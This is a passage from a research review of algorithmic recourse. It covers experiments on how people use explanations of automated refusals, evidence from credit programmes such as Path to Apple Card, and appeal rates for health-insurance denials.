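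The second and third experiments tested whether other explanations worked better than reason codes. The second, with 100 people in the analysis, used a bar chart showing how much each skill counted. The third, with 102, showed two counterfactual explanations side by side. In each pair of figures in the table, the second is for reason codes.

| Format compared with reason codes | Successful plans | Semesters when timetable fits | Semesters when timetable clashes | Prefer this format to reason codes |
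|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual explanation | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactual explanations | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

The bar chart did not raise the success rate, and it made plans slightly slower when the timetable clashed. Participants who saw that one skill counted for almost twice as much as the others tended to insist on learning it, even if its course came late.

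Two counterfactual explanations raised the success rate by 16 percentage points. The third experiment also included timetables that fitted only one of the two explanations. Most participants spotted the faster option, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. But when neither option was fast, people usually chose one of them instead of looking for a third, and some wrote that they had no choice.

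The best format therefore depends on what the applicant needs. Two counterfactual explanations would suit a student who has plenty of time and cares only about eventually being hired. A student facing eviction would do better with reason codes, at least if neither explanation suggests changes the student could make in time.

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that clashes like these are probably the norm, because no model can have data on everything that matters to an applicant. For instance, a parent whose childcare duties rule out extra shifts can't follow advice to earn more. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show how often such clashes happen, because the researchers designed the timetables to produce them. When the advice fitted the timetable, counterfactual explanations were slightly better than reason codes.

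The reason codes in the experiment were also more helpful than those in a typical refusal letter. All four skills were things the student could improve, each course added exactly one star, and the ranking reflected the model's true weights. Participants had also practised beforehand, with feedback on whether their plans worked. An applicant who reads "Excessive obligations in relation to income" has no timetable of options and no practice round, so the 77% success rate probably overstates how well people can use real reason codes.

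### Tools for adjusting the advice

People who receive a recommendation could correct what it overlooks. GAM Coach, an interactive tool that Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues presented in 2023, lets users limit how far each feature can change and say how difficult the change would be for them. It then produces new plans to compare. Upadhyay and colleagues report that participants found the tool useful and preferred personalised plans to the default ones. According to Tominaga and colleagues, the study also found that plans were more actionable when they contained fewer changes and when people could control those changes. However, the plans were not based on the participants' own profiles, so participants did not have to face the constraints they entered in their own lives.

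Koh, Kim and Jo (2024), in *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization*, looked more closely at which controls help. They recruited 30 people from their own institution, 26 of them men, with an average age of 27. Each participant took on the profiles of real borrowers from Lending Club, an American online lender, and invented any other details they needed about the borrower's life. All of the profiles had been rejected by a model. Participants had to find a useful plan within five rounds of requests, each producing up to three proposals.

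The prototype offered two kinds of control. Participants could rule changes out, for example by fixing the borrower's home ownership or capping a rise in income at $200. They could also give each feature a weight to show how hard it was to change. Everyone completed two tasks with each of four versions of the interface: one with both controls, one with neither, and two with only one of them.

Participants found a plan they considered useful in 55 of 60 tasks when they could rule changes out, 54 of 60 when they could set weights, and 57 of 60 when they could do both. They needed just over two rounds on average in all three versions. Although these results differed very little, ruling changes out reduced frustration, while setting weights increased mental demand and effort. When both controls were available, people used the weights much less than when they had only the weights. Participants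 rated plans as more actionable and satisfactory with either control than with none.

People find it easiest to say what they cannot do, but in Budde and colleagues' simulations, these hard constraints often left the system with no valid recommendation, while rankings by preference did little harm. Koh and colleagues did not often run into this problem, perhaps because their participants could invent a borrower with few constraints. Someone with a sick relative and a fixed rent might rule out far more options. The success rates of 90% and above also count any plan that a participant found useful for an imaginary person, so they are closer to satisfaction scores than to completion rates.

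Designers also have to decide how firmly to steer people. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared two interfaces in a fictional lending task. The guided interface asked users about their preferences and led them towards a plan. The exploratory one showed alternative plans and let users change the details freely. The internship experiments suggest a risk with the guided interface, since participants who were shown a specific plan often stopped looking for a better one.

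Habits may limit what any interface can achieve. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) gave counterfactual explanations to people playing an abstract simulation game. Players learned more from explanations that were as close as possible to their own choices than from ones selected for plausibility. Tominaga and colleagues report that the players also tended to adopt strategies similar to those they had already used. If the same is true of borrowers, they might be more likely to follow advice to do slightly more of something familiar than advice to start something new, even if both require an equally large change. A game without a real-world context is weak evidence for this, though.

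People may also like personalised tools because they are asked what they want, whatever the quality of the plan. *Personalizing explanations in AI-based decisions* (Uth, Valera and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that matched or ignored people's stated preferences. According to Budde and colleagues' summary of the results, people were more satisfied when they could express a preference, but advice that followed the preference did not consistently produce better reactions. A tool could therefore score well in a user test without giving better advice, and users' satisfaction would not help them carry out steps such as paying off a debt.

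### Reactions to a rejection letter

Other experiments examine how people feel about a refusal and the organisation behind it. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that they wanted to buy a house and AI systems at five banks had refused them a loan. Each participant read all five refusal letters in random order. One letter gave no reason. Two gave a brief reason, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The last two offered advice, saying the applicant would have a higher chance of approval if they earned 10% more or asked for 10% less money.

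The table shows average ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, calculated from the paper's statistical models. Actionability covers whether people knew what to do next time and thought it would be easy to succeed.

| Letter | Actionability | Fairness of the decision | Attractiveness of the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.71 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Brief reason (average of two letters) | 3.12 | 2.97 | 2.72 |
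| Increase income by 10% | 3.55 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| Ask for 10% less | 3.94 | 3.37 | 3.00 |

Most of the improvement came from giving any reason at all. A brief reason raised the actionability rating by 1.41 points over no reason, and specific advice added another 0.63. American lenders already have to give reasons, at least on request, so adding specific advice to their letters might produce only the smaller gain.

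Participants thought that asking for less money was easier than earning more, as the researchers had expected. But they found the bank that suggested a smaller loan less attractive. Langer and Valera explain that people ask for a particular amount for a reason. A buyer who needs $300,000 for a house can type $270,000 into the form in seconds, but would then be unable to buy the house. Most cost functions would treat this as an easy change, because they measure how hard it is to change the application and ignore what the applicant loses.

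Specific advice can also cause offence. Langer and Valera cite earlier research in which participants found it impolite to tell someone to raise their income by changing jobs.

The experiment cannot separate the value of having something to do from the value of understanding the decision. "Increase your income by 10%" gives more information about the model than "insufficient monthly income", so people may have liked it for that reason alone. Participants also saw an older version of one brief reason, which mentioned the bank balance when it should have mentioned the loan amount, so the comparison between brief reasons and advice mixes different features.

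Counterfactual explanations seem to suit refusals better than other decisions. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), a conjoint analysis in which people chose between explanations that differed in several respects, reports that counterfactual explanations were unpopular except after a bad outcome such as a refused loan. This fits the preferences in the internship experiments, although there, too, people's preferences did not match their performance.

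In a later study, *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2026) gave 534 participants a scenario in which they were refused a car loan. They asked participants whether they accepted the decision, and only then showed them a recommendation. They report that participants who rejected the decision at first found the recommendation less reasonable and less actionable, and ended up with a more negative view of the decision. Some changed their minds when they felt that the recommendation explained the lender's criteria or offered a realistic plan.

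The researchers did not assign people's first reactions at random, so a general distrust of AI could explain both the early and the late ratings. But if the first reaction does matter, a well-designed recommendation may be least helpful to the people angriest about the refusal, some of whom might prefer to appeal.

The same team's 2025 paper, *The Role of Initial Acceptance Attitudes Toward AI Decisions in Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguishes how reasonable a recommendation seems from how actionable it seems. As Budde and colleagues summarise it, final acceptance of the decision rose with how reasonable the recommendation seemed. Acceptance also rose with how actionable it seemed, but only at the low end of the scale. People cared whether they could follow the recommendation at all, but making it easier beyond that point had no clear effect on their acceptance.

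This result is about acceptance of the refusal, which can be a misleading goal. A lender may be pleased if customers take a refusal calmly, but a customer who was wrongly refused would be better off contesting it. All the ratings in Langer and Valera's experiment could improve without any more people getting loans. The researchers also warn that someone who follows the advice and is later refused again may react worse than someone who never received any.

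### Human judgements of effort

Some researchers use human judgements to improve cost functions. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) presents a questionnaire for rating how actionable a piece of advice is. In two studies, one group's ratings of different recourse methods agreed with another group's choices when comparing explanations in pairs. This suggests that people share some sense of which advice is easier to act on, and that a short questionnaire can detect it. Agreement about which advice is easier does not show that people would follow it.

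Collecting enough human comparisons to train a cost function is expensive. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, presented at the machine-learning conference AISTATS in 2026, proposes having large language models make comparisons in place of people. It tests popular cost functions against four minimal requirements for a meaningful measure of distance. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model performed best, but only when language models supplied additional comparisons.

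This may be a sensible way to build an average cost function, since a language model's training data presumably includes many accounts of how hard it is to change jobs or pay off a credit card. But ratings in the car-loan experiment varied with the person, and a model standing in for applicants has no information about whether a particular applicant's spending goes on medical treatment. Passing the four tests also shows only that a cost function is a sensible measure of distance. In the car-loan experiment, two sensible measures of distance barely predicted people's willingness to act once the changes were large.

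### From a click to a completed change

Reading the advice was part of the task in these experiments, so participants avoided most of the steps between a refusal and a reversal, such as requesting their reasons, opening a letter and finding the relevant paragraph. Upadhyay and colleagues hid two attention checks in each experiment by replacing the hiring manager's feedback with an instruction to skip the task. Of the 373 people who completed the three experiments, 71 (19%) missed at least one check. The researchers excluded them, as is normal, so the published success rates apply to people who read the note, whereas a lender also sends letters to people who will not read them.

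Participants didn't have to carry out the changes either. In the internship experiments, a participant could add a semester of statistics with one click, without paying fees, attending classes or risking a bad grade. The car-loan participants waited two weeks, but only for the lender's reply. The experiments therefore can't show how many people who start a change, such as paying off a debt, would finish it.

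The internship participants were also planning for a student who might lose a home, while they themselves could lose only a few cents. A person facing eviction might search much harder for the fast route, or might be too worried to search well. People also know things about their own lives that a counsellor doesn't, such as which course they would fail. The finding that exact advice can distract people from a deadline is a good reason to test letters before sending them, but the gap between 2.90 and 2.47 semesters does not estimate how much time real applicants would lose.

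Langer and Valera suspect that specific advice would matter more to people who had actually been refused a home loan. Just over half of their participants had applied for a bank loan before, and whether they had done so did not predict their reactions. This is weak evidence that the scenario was realistic, since applying for a loan is different from being refused one.

Real stakes might make people more willing to act, because they could get an actual loan. But acting would also be harder, because they would actually have to work longer hours or repay debt. The car-loan participants leaned towards no on average, even though saying yes committed them to nothing, but many of the plans they rated were more demanding than any a sensible lender would send. De Toni and colleagues hoped that new legal requirements for AI systems would eventually supply the information needed to build a more realistic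 test. Credit records offer a more direct approach, because they show what people did about their own debts.

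## Field evidence from credit: do rejected or low-scoring people take the steps?

Goldman Sachs, which issues Apple's credit card, uses an algorithm that accepts or rejects applicants within seconds, according to VentureBeat's *Goldman explains Apple Card algorithmic rejections including bankruptcies* (2020). Since June 2020, some rejected applicants have received an offer to join Path to Apple Card, which gives them a list of changes to make and a chance to reapply. This is recourse in the strict sense, offered after an automated decision.

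### Path to Apple Card

According to Apple's support page, Goldman Sachs invites a refused applicant only if it decides that she could meet its requirements after completing the steps. The lender in Olckers and Walsh's model also had its own reasons to invite only some people. The steps vary by applicant and may include making every required payment on time, clearing overdue balances, or reducing credit card and personal loan debt to a set target. The Mac Observer's *'Path to Apple Card' Helps You Get Approved for Apple Card* gives the example of reducing debt to below $1,000, which is almost exactly what the hypothetical applicant with $3,250 of debt had to do. Bankruptcy, foreclosure, repossession or a debt sent to collections ends an applicant's participation.

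Participants receive a monthly progress email. At launch, the programme could run for four months, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants*. To cut her debt to $1,000 in that time, the hypothetical applicant would have to pay off about $560 a month, whereas paying off $50 a month would reduce it by $200.

Anyone who completes the steps gets an invitation to reapply that is valid for 14 days. After that, Goldman Sachs may judge the application by its standard criteria instead of the programme's requirements. Keeping the requirements fixed for a short time partly solves the problem of advice that expires. But Apple warns that a fall in income or a rise in monthly payments during the programme could still affect the decision. According to small print quoted by a user in the forum thread *path to Apple Card* (2020), completing the steps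 did not guarantee approval. The deadline also adds another point where people can drop out, since someone can complete every step and then miss the email.

The only enrolment figure comes from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), which examined whether the card's lending discriminated against women. It puts enrolment at more than 70,000 and approvals at nearly 5,000. That is about 7%, but the first participants were only then nearing the end, so it is not a completion rate. The regulator added that nearly a third were on track for approval within weeks. If that meant a third of everyone enrolled, not counting those already approved, up to 40% of participants might soon have had a card. This was a forecast, and the regulator did not publish the outcome.

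In January 2024, Apple (2024) announced that over 200,000 people had been approved after enrolling and following the steps, which appears to be its latest figure. This shows that many people can complete recourse when a lender offers it, but Apple didn't say how many people Goldman Sachs had refused or invited, how many had enrolled or how many had dropped out. The approval rate would be about half if 400,000 people had enrolled, but only about a fifth if a million had. Uptake among everyone refused could be far lower, since millions of people applied in the card's first few months alone. Apple had more than 12 million cardholders by January 2024, so roughly one in 60 had come through the scheme.

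The future of Path to Apple Card is uncertain. Apple (2026) announced in January that Chase would replace Goldman Sachs as the card's issuer in about 24 months, but did not mention the scheme. Chase was still preparing to take over in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave* (2026). If Chase scores applicants with a different model, completing the steps Goldman Sachs has set may no longer lead to approval.

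### Showing people their credit score

Field experiments give better information about the early steps, although the people in them had not recently been refused anything. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, followed 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender, whose average age was 25. In June 2015, Sallie Mae began showing all its customers their FICO score, a widely used American credit score, on its website, with two reason codes beside it.

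Sallie Mae randomly chose about 90% of the borrowers and emailed them every quarter to say they could see their score. The others could visit the same page but received no emails about it. For privacy reasons, the emails did not contain the score, so borrowers had to log in to see it.

Most people who received the emails did not view the page, although it offered free, personal information on their lender's site. Of those emailed, 21% opened the first email and 48% opened at least one in the first year. By the end of that year, 21.4% had viewed the page, about 8 percentage points more than in the control group. After two years and eight emails, the figure was 31.4%, compared with 19.0% in the control group. A refused applicant has a stronger reason to look, but would also have much more to do afterwards.

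The emails changed behaviour a little. After a year, 17.5% of the control group had a recent payment at least 30 days late, and the emails reduced this share by 0.7 percentage points. They raised the average FICO score by 0.7 points, from a base of 676. The share of people scoring above 620, a common minimum for American mortgages, rose by just under half a percentage point.

These averages include the majority who never viewed the page. Homonoff and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who viewed it only because of the emails, essentially by dividing the overall effect by the 8-point difference in viewing. For this group, late payments fell by 9 percentage points and scores rose by 8.2 points. The calculation assumes that the emails worked only by getting people to view the page. If the emails also reminded some people to pay a bill, the true effect of viewing is smaller.

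Repeated reminders do not seem to explain the result. Sallie Mae stopped emailing one group after three quarters. A year later, that group viewed the page less often than people who were still receiving emails, but its late payments and scores were not significantly different. People may have taken a single step with a lasting effect, such as setting up automatic payments. Among those who kept receiving emails, the effect on scores stayed fairly steady for two years, while the effect on late payments faded until it was no longer statistically significant.

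Borrowers with scores between 600 and 638, the second-lowest tenth, responded most. Their late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points across the other nine groups. People in the lowest tenth also had many late payments but did not improve as much. Two-thirds of their overdue accounts were at least 90 days late, compared with one-third in the second-lowest tenth, so they probably needed far more money to catch up. Homonoff and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bracha and Meier in which payment reminders helped only the people with the lowest scores, so it isn't settled which borrowers respond best.

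The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that people fail to act because nobody has told them what to do. About 30% of borrowers saw reason codes with no direct implication for action, such as the length of their credit history. Late payments also fell among borrowers without any actionable reason code. In a survey a year after the start, over 90% of respondents in the control group correctly classified all but one of the listed behaviours as good or bad for their credit, but only about half could give the right range for their own score. The emails raised that share by 7.1 percentage points, mainly because fewer people overestimated their score, but did not improve general knowledge about credit.

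For some people, then, learning where they stand may matter more than receiving a list of steps. A refusal already gives an applicant some of that information. But fewer than 1% of borrowers answered the survey, and they had higher scores than the rest, so people with poor credit may know less than the respondents did.

### A loan that builds a credit record

Unlike viewing a score, following most recommendations costs money. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) tested a product that people buy to improve their credit, a credit-builder loan from St. Louis Community Credit Union. Instead of giving the borrower $600 at the start, the credit union puts it in a restricted account and releases $50 after each of 12 monthly payments of about $54. The borrower pays about $48 over the year for a record of regular payments, which credit bureaus treat like those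 on any other instalment loan.

Between October 2014 and February 2015, surveyors approached people in the credit union's branches and asked whether they wanted to build their credit. Of the 2,269 members who said yes and started a survey, 1,531 were also interested in this loan. The average FICO score among those who had one was about 560. Nearly two-thirds held less than one monthly payment in their accounts at the credit union.

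The researchers randomly assigned these 1,531 people to two groups. They encouraged 789 to open the loan on the spot. They told the other 742 to complete about 50 minutes of free online financial education first, though staff often waived this requirement. Only six people started the course.

Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had opened the loan, compared with 12% of the group with the extra step. Merely announcing a course cut uptake by more than half. Even the 30% covers only people who had just said they were interested and had heard a sales pitch in person. If we assume the 738 uninterested members would not have opened the loan, uptake falls to about 20%. That figure still excludes anyone who told the surveyors they did not want to build their credit.

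Easier access to the loan had no detectable effect on average scores (an estimated fall of 1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7). Some people gained and others lost, depending on how much they were already borrowing. Burke and colleagues ranked people by an index of instalment borrowing, which covers both loans with fixed regular payments and recent credit enquiries.

| Existing instalment borrowing | Effect of easier access on score after 6 months | After 12 months |
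|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +15 points | +13 points |
| Highest third | −17 points | −15 points |

The figures cover everyone in each third, including the many who never opened the loan. Burke and colleagues estimate that people in the lowest third who opened the loan because of the easier process gained roughly 70 to 80 points. They found no clear evidence that effects still differed between people at 18 months.

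In the highest third, easier access also led to more missed payments, mostly on loans people already had. Paying $54 a month seems to have been too much for many of them, even though they could withdraw $50 straight after paying. About 40% of all users were more than 30 days late on the credit-builder loan itself at some point, and a late payment stays on an American credit report for seven years.

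Some people in St. Louis tried to improve their credit and ended up further from approval. Recourse theory makes little allowance for this kind of failure. In Olckers and Walsh's model, an applicant who does not complete the requirement simply remains refused. A lender that recommended a new product to every refused applicant could harm those who already had loans to repay.

In the trial, scores rose by 11 points more among people who opened the loan than among those who did not. Since the loan had no effect on average, Burke and colleagues conclude that it attracted people whose credit was already improving. Comparing users with non-users would have made the loan look responsible for that improvement. Path to Apple Card probably attracts similar people, so some of the 200,000 might have qualified later without any emails.

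### Refusal notices and errors in credit reports

Some refusals may rest on errors in the applicant's credit report. Under the U.S. Code (2022), a lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must notify the applicant that she can dispute the report's accuracy with the credit bureau. According to United Way's *Adverse action notice your rights*, the notice must also tell her that she can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it.

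A dispute is a form of appeal, but it goes to the credit bureau rather than the lender. A refused applicant has to get their credit report, find the error, dispute it, wait for a correction, and then reapply or ask the lender to reconsider. Apple tells refused applicants to check their credit report for common errors before reapplying, and warns that they might otherwise get the same decision.

The total number of disputes does not measure how many people act on a refusal, because people can dispute errors without having been refused, and one person may dispute several entries with several bureaus. The right to a free report is a better starting point because it depends on having received a notice. If lenders reported how many notices they sent, and bureaus reported how many people claimed the free report, disputed something in it and won a correction, researchers could see where people stopped.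 They would need a further record to see whether the lender then changed its answer.

The right denominator for the dispute rate is the number of refused applicants whose reports contain an error that matters. A low rate among all refused applicants could mean that people overlook errors or that most reports are accurate.

People who contest a decision may also differ from the people lenders refuse most often. Those who complained to the New York State Department of Financial Services about Apple Card generally had good access to credit elsewhere. Almost all of them complained because earlier applications had led them to expect a better result. Someone used to refusals may have less reason to suspect an error.

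### Behaviour, scores and approvals

A borrower can start paying on time without her score rising much, and a higher score may not get her a loan. The evidence on repayment, scores and loan approval comes from different groups of people.

| Evidence | Behaviour | Score | Later application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonoff and colleagues: student-loan borrowers | Share with late payments fell by 0.7 percentage points | Average rose by 0.7 points | Not measured |
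| Burke and colleagues: credit union members | 30% opened the loan, or 12% with an extra step; missed payments rose among those with the most existing borrowing | No average change; up 15 or down 17 points after six months, depending on existing borrowing | Not measured |
| Path to Apple Card: refused applicants who enrolled | Not published | Not published | Over 200,000 approvals by January 2024 |

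Apple's *Designed to support your financial health* describes FICO scores above 660 as favourable for approval. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that viewing a score raises it by 8.2 points, which would leave someone who starts at 640 below that level. The group that benefited most from the credit-builder loan had an average score of about 535, and 75 more points would bring it only to 610. The gain could still save money for people who can already borrow, though that is different from reversing a refusal. Burke and colleagues calculate that an improvement of about this size would cut the interest rate on a four-year car loan by around 1.5 percentage points, from 16.1%.

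Goldman Sachs also considers an applicant's income and how much of it is left after monthly debt payments, so a higher score may not be enough for approval. An applicant can also be approved without changing her behaviour, for instance because an old late payment has dropped off her report or the bank has relaxed its standards.

New borrowing is a poor substitute for data on applications. The emails in Homonoff and colleagues' experiment raised the share of people with a credit card or similar account by 0.3 percentage points, but the increase was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Burke and colleagues found no average change in other borrowing from the credit union. Neither set of records distinguishes people who applied and were refused from people who never applied.

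### What a lender would have to publish

Goldman Sachs probably has most of the missing numbers for Path to Apple Card, since it decides on applications, sets the programme's terms and manages the monthly emails. For anyone to calculate a real uptake rate, it would have to follow everyone refused in a given month until they had all had time to finish the programme and reapply, and then publish six counts.

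| Count for one month's refusals | What it adds |
|---|---|
| People refused | The denominator for judging protection against refusals |
| People invited | The share of refused people who receive an offer |
| People who enrolled | Uptake among those invited |
| People who completed every step | The completion rate |
| People who reapplied within the 14 days | Losses between finishing and reapplying |
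| People approved | The share who succeed, out of any of the groups above |

Following the people refused in a single month avoids the problem with the 2021 figures, which mixed people who were nearly finished with people who had just joined. The bank would also have to count people rather than applications, because the same person can apply more than once.

A breakdown of why people left would help to separate those who faced obstacles from those who chose to leave. Results for each type of step would also help, since paying bills on time for four months may be much easier than clearing $2,250 of debt.

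Even complete counts would not show how many approvals the scheme caused. To estimate that, the bank could randomly leave some eligible applicants uninvited and publish how many of them later reapplied successfully. If, hypothetically, 30% of invited applicants and 22% of uninvited ones eventually got a card, the invitation would have produced eight more approvals per 100 people invited. The comparison would still miss applicants whom the bank would have accepted immediately without the scheme.

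## Records of appeals: how many people challenge a decision

Appealing doesn't require people to change their situation, so one might expect more people to appeal than to attempt recourse. American health insurance is the best place to check this, because insurers have to report some of the counts that lenders don't publish.

An insurer can refuse to pay for treatment a patient has already had, or refuse to approve treatment in advance. The patient can appeal either decision by asking the insurer to reconsider. The published counts do not separate denials made by algorithms from denials made by people, so the appeal rates cover both.

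### Claims for treatment already received

HealthCare.gov is the federal marketplace for individual health insurance. In 2024, its insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of the total, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. Patients appealed 262,982 of those denials, about 0.3%. The true number is slightly higher because the government withholds any count below ten.

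Insurers upheld 165,863 of the denials that patients appealed. KFF reports this as 66%, but dividing that count by the number of appeals gives 63%, and KFF does not explain the difference. With either figure, roughly a third of appeals succeeded, and insurers reversed only about one in 900 of all denials.

The 0.3% is hard to interpret because many of the 85 million denials may not have been worth contesting. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, made up 25% of the reasons that insurers reported. A patient may lose nothing when an insurer rejects a duplicate. Another 13% of the reasons concerned services that the policy excluded. Only 5% concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary, the kind of judgement a patient would have most reason to challenge. Insurers classified the largest share, 36%, as "other".

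If 5% of the 85 million denials were about medical necessity, that would be about 4.3 million denials. Even if every recorded appeal had concerned one of these, patients would have appealed only about 6% of them. This upper limit is rough, because insurers can report several reasons for one claim and gave reasons only for plans they still offered in 2026.

The records also miss some successful challenges. The 85 million excludes claims that an insurer first denied and then paid after the clinic resubmitted them, for example with a misspelled name corrected.

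The appeal rate also depends on whether one counts claims or people, since one patient can have dozens of claims in a year. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. That is over 30 times the rate for claims, though not every problem in the survey was a denial.

### Requests for approval in advance

Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Private insurers run a version called Medicare Advantage and require approval in advance, known as prior authorisation, for many expensive services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. About a quarter of these were partial denials, such as approving only 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions.

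Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

The table compares these results with those from HealthCare.gov and traditional Medicare. The government runs traditional Medicare itself and requires prior authorisation for only a few of its services. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

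| Programme | Type of decision | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, 2024 | Payment after treatment | 85 million | 0.3% | About a third | 0.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Approval in advance | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | Approval in advance | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

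The Medicare Advantage and HealthCare.gov figures cover different kinds of denial, so the higher appeal rate in Medicare Advantage doesn't show that older people are more assertive. Being refused prior authorisation can stop a patient from getting treatment at all, whereas a denial after treatment is a dispute about who pays. Prior authorisation also covers expensive services such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, while the HealthCare.gov figures cover claims of every kind.

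Patients often have help, too. Doctors submit the original requests and hold the medical records, so they probably file many of the appeals, although the federal figures do not show how many. They also know the procedure and may have staff to handle it. A refused borrower has no such help, so 11.5% is probably higher than the rate among people who have to appeal on their own.

Appeal rates also differ between insurers, ranging in 2024 from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may have less reason to challenge its decisions. Kaiser also reversed the smallest share of appealed denials, 51.0%, while Centene reversed the largest, 95.5%.

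### What the unchallenged denials might contain

The 80.7% overturn rate probably wouldn't hold for the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed, because doctors have limited time and can pick the strong cases to appeal. Some strong cases may also go unappealed because the patient is too ill to pursue them. The first effect is probably larger, but a count of appeals isn't enough to confirm this.

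The next table shows how much depends on the answer. Each row assumes a different success rate for the unchallenged Medicare Advantage denials.

| Share of unchallenged denials that an appeal would have reversed (assumed) | Reversible denials that nobody challenged | Share of all reversible denials that insurers did reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36,000 | 91% |
| 10% | 360,000 | 51% |
| 40% | 1.5 million | 21% |
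| 80.7%, as for appealed denials | 2.9 million | 11.5% |

If one in ten of the unchallenged denials was reversible, about as many reversible denials were left standing as were reversed. The published figures are consistent with an appeals system that reverses either nine in ten reversible denials or about one in nine.

Changes over time give a hint about which is closer. Patients or doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80% throughout. Reversals therefore rose from between 6 and 7.5 per 100 denials in 2019 to 9.3 in 2024. The four extra appeals per 100 denials produced at least 1.8 extra reversals, a success rate of about 45% or more.

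If the mix of denials had stayed the same, this would mean that many people who previously would not have appealed had good cases, and the good cases would probably not have run out at exactly 11.5%. But the mix probably changed, because Medicare Advantage grew from 22 million to 33 million members and some insurers revised which services needed approval.

Traditional Medicare's figures for 2022 show how unreliable the appeal rate is as a guide to selection.

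| Service | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

An analyst can't infer from the appeal rate how much stronger the appealed cases were. Few people appealed equipment denials and most of them won, which fits the idea that only people with strong cases appeal. But patients appealed hospital outpatient denials far less often than ambulance denials and won slightly less often, and Kaiser had both a low appeal rate and a low overturn rate.

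A reversal does not prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. The insurer may then have been right to refuse on the evidence it had, although the patient still had to wait. This makes it very hard to judge an algorithm by its overturn rate, because a good model given incomplete forms could be overturned as often as a bad model given complete ones.

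A better test would be to take a random sample of denials that nobody appealed and have independent clinicians decide them again with full medical records. That would estimate, without relying on who chose to appeal, how many patients had a case strong enough to win.

### Why the 2025 rates do not show a trend

A federal rule required insurers to post prior authorisation figures for 2025 on their websites by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected these figures from the largest insurers. These insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 43% in the HealthCare.gov marketplace and 47% in Medicaid managed care, where private plans provide public insurance mainly for people on low incomes.

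The 67% and the previous year's 80.7% measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers became much less willing to change their decisions.

| | 2024 figure: 80.7% | 2025 figure: 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | All Medicare Advantage insurers | Six large insurers, with 69% of enrolment |
| Requests | Standard and urgent | Standard only |
| Averaging | Every appeal counts equally | Insurers count in proportion to their enrolment |

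The averaging method alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 900 appeals and reverses 90% of them, while the other receives 100 and reverses 40%. The overturn rate is 85% if every appeal counts equally, but 65% if the insurers' rates are weighted by enrolment, because each insurer then counts for half.

The real insurers differ in a similar way. In 2025, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials and Kaiser reversed 40%. If Kaiser's members still appealed as rarely as in 2024, weighting by enrolment would give those few appeals a large influence on the average.

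The HealthCare.gov rates are also hard to compare, because the 43% rate for 2025 covers requests for approval before treatment, while the overturn rate of about a third for 2024 covers claims after treatment.

The new rule also doesn't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, which is the most useful number for measuring uptake. They have to publish the share of appeals that succeeded, but as KFF notes, an insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. The 2025 figures are newer and cover more programmes, but they can't show how many people appealed. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees these insurers, has proposed making them publish the counts as well.

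### What happens when the insurer refuses again

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. In the HealthCare.gov marketplace and Medicaid managed care, patients have to ask for any independent medical review themselves.

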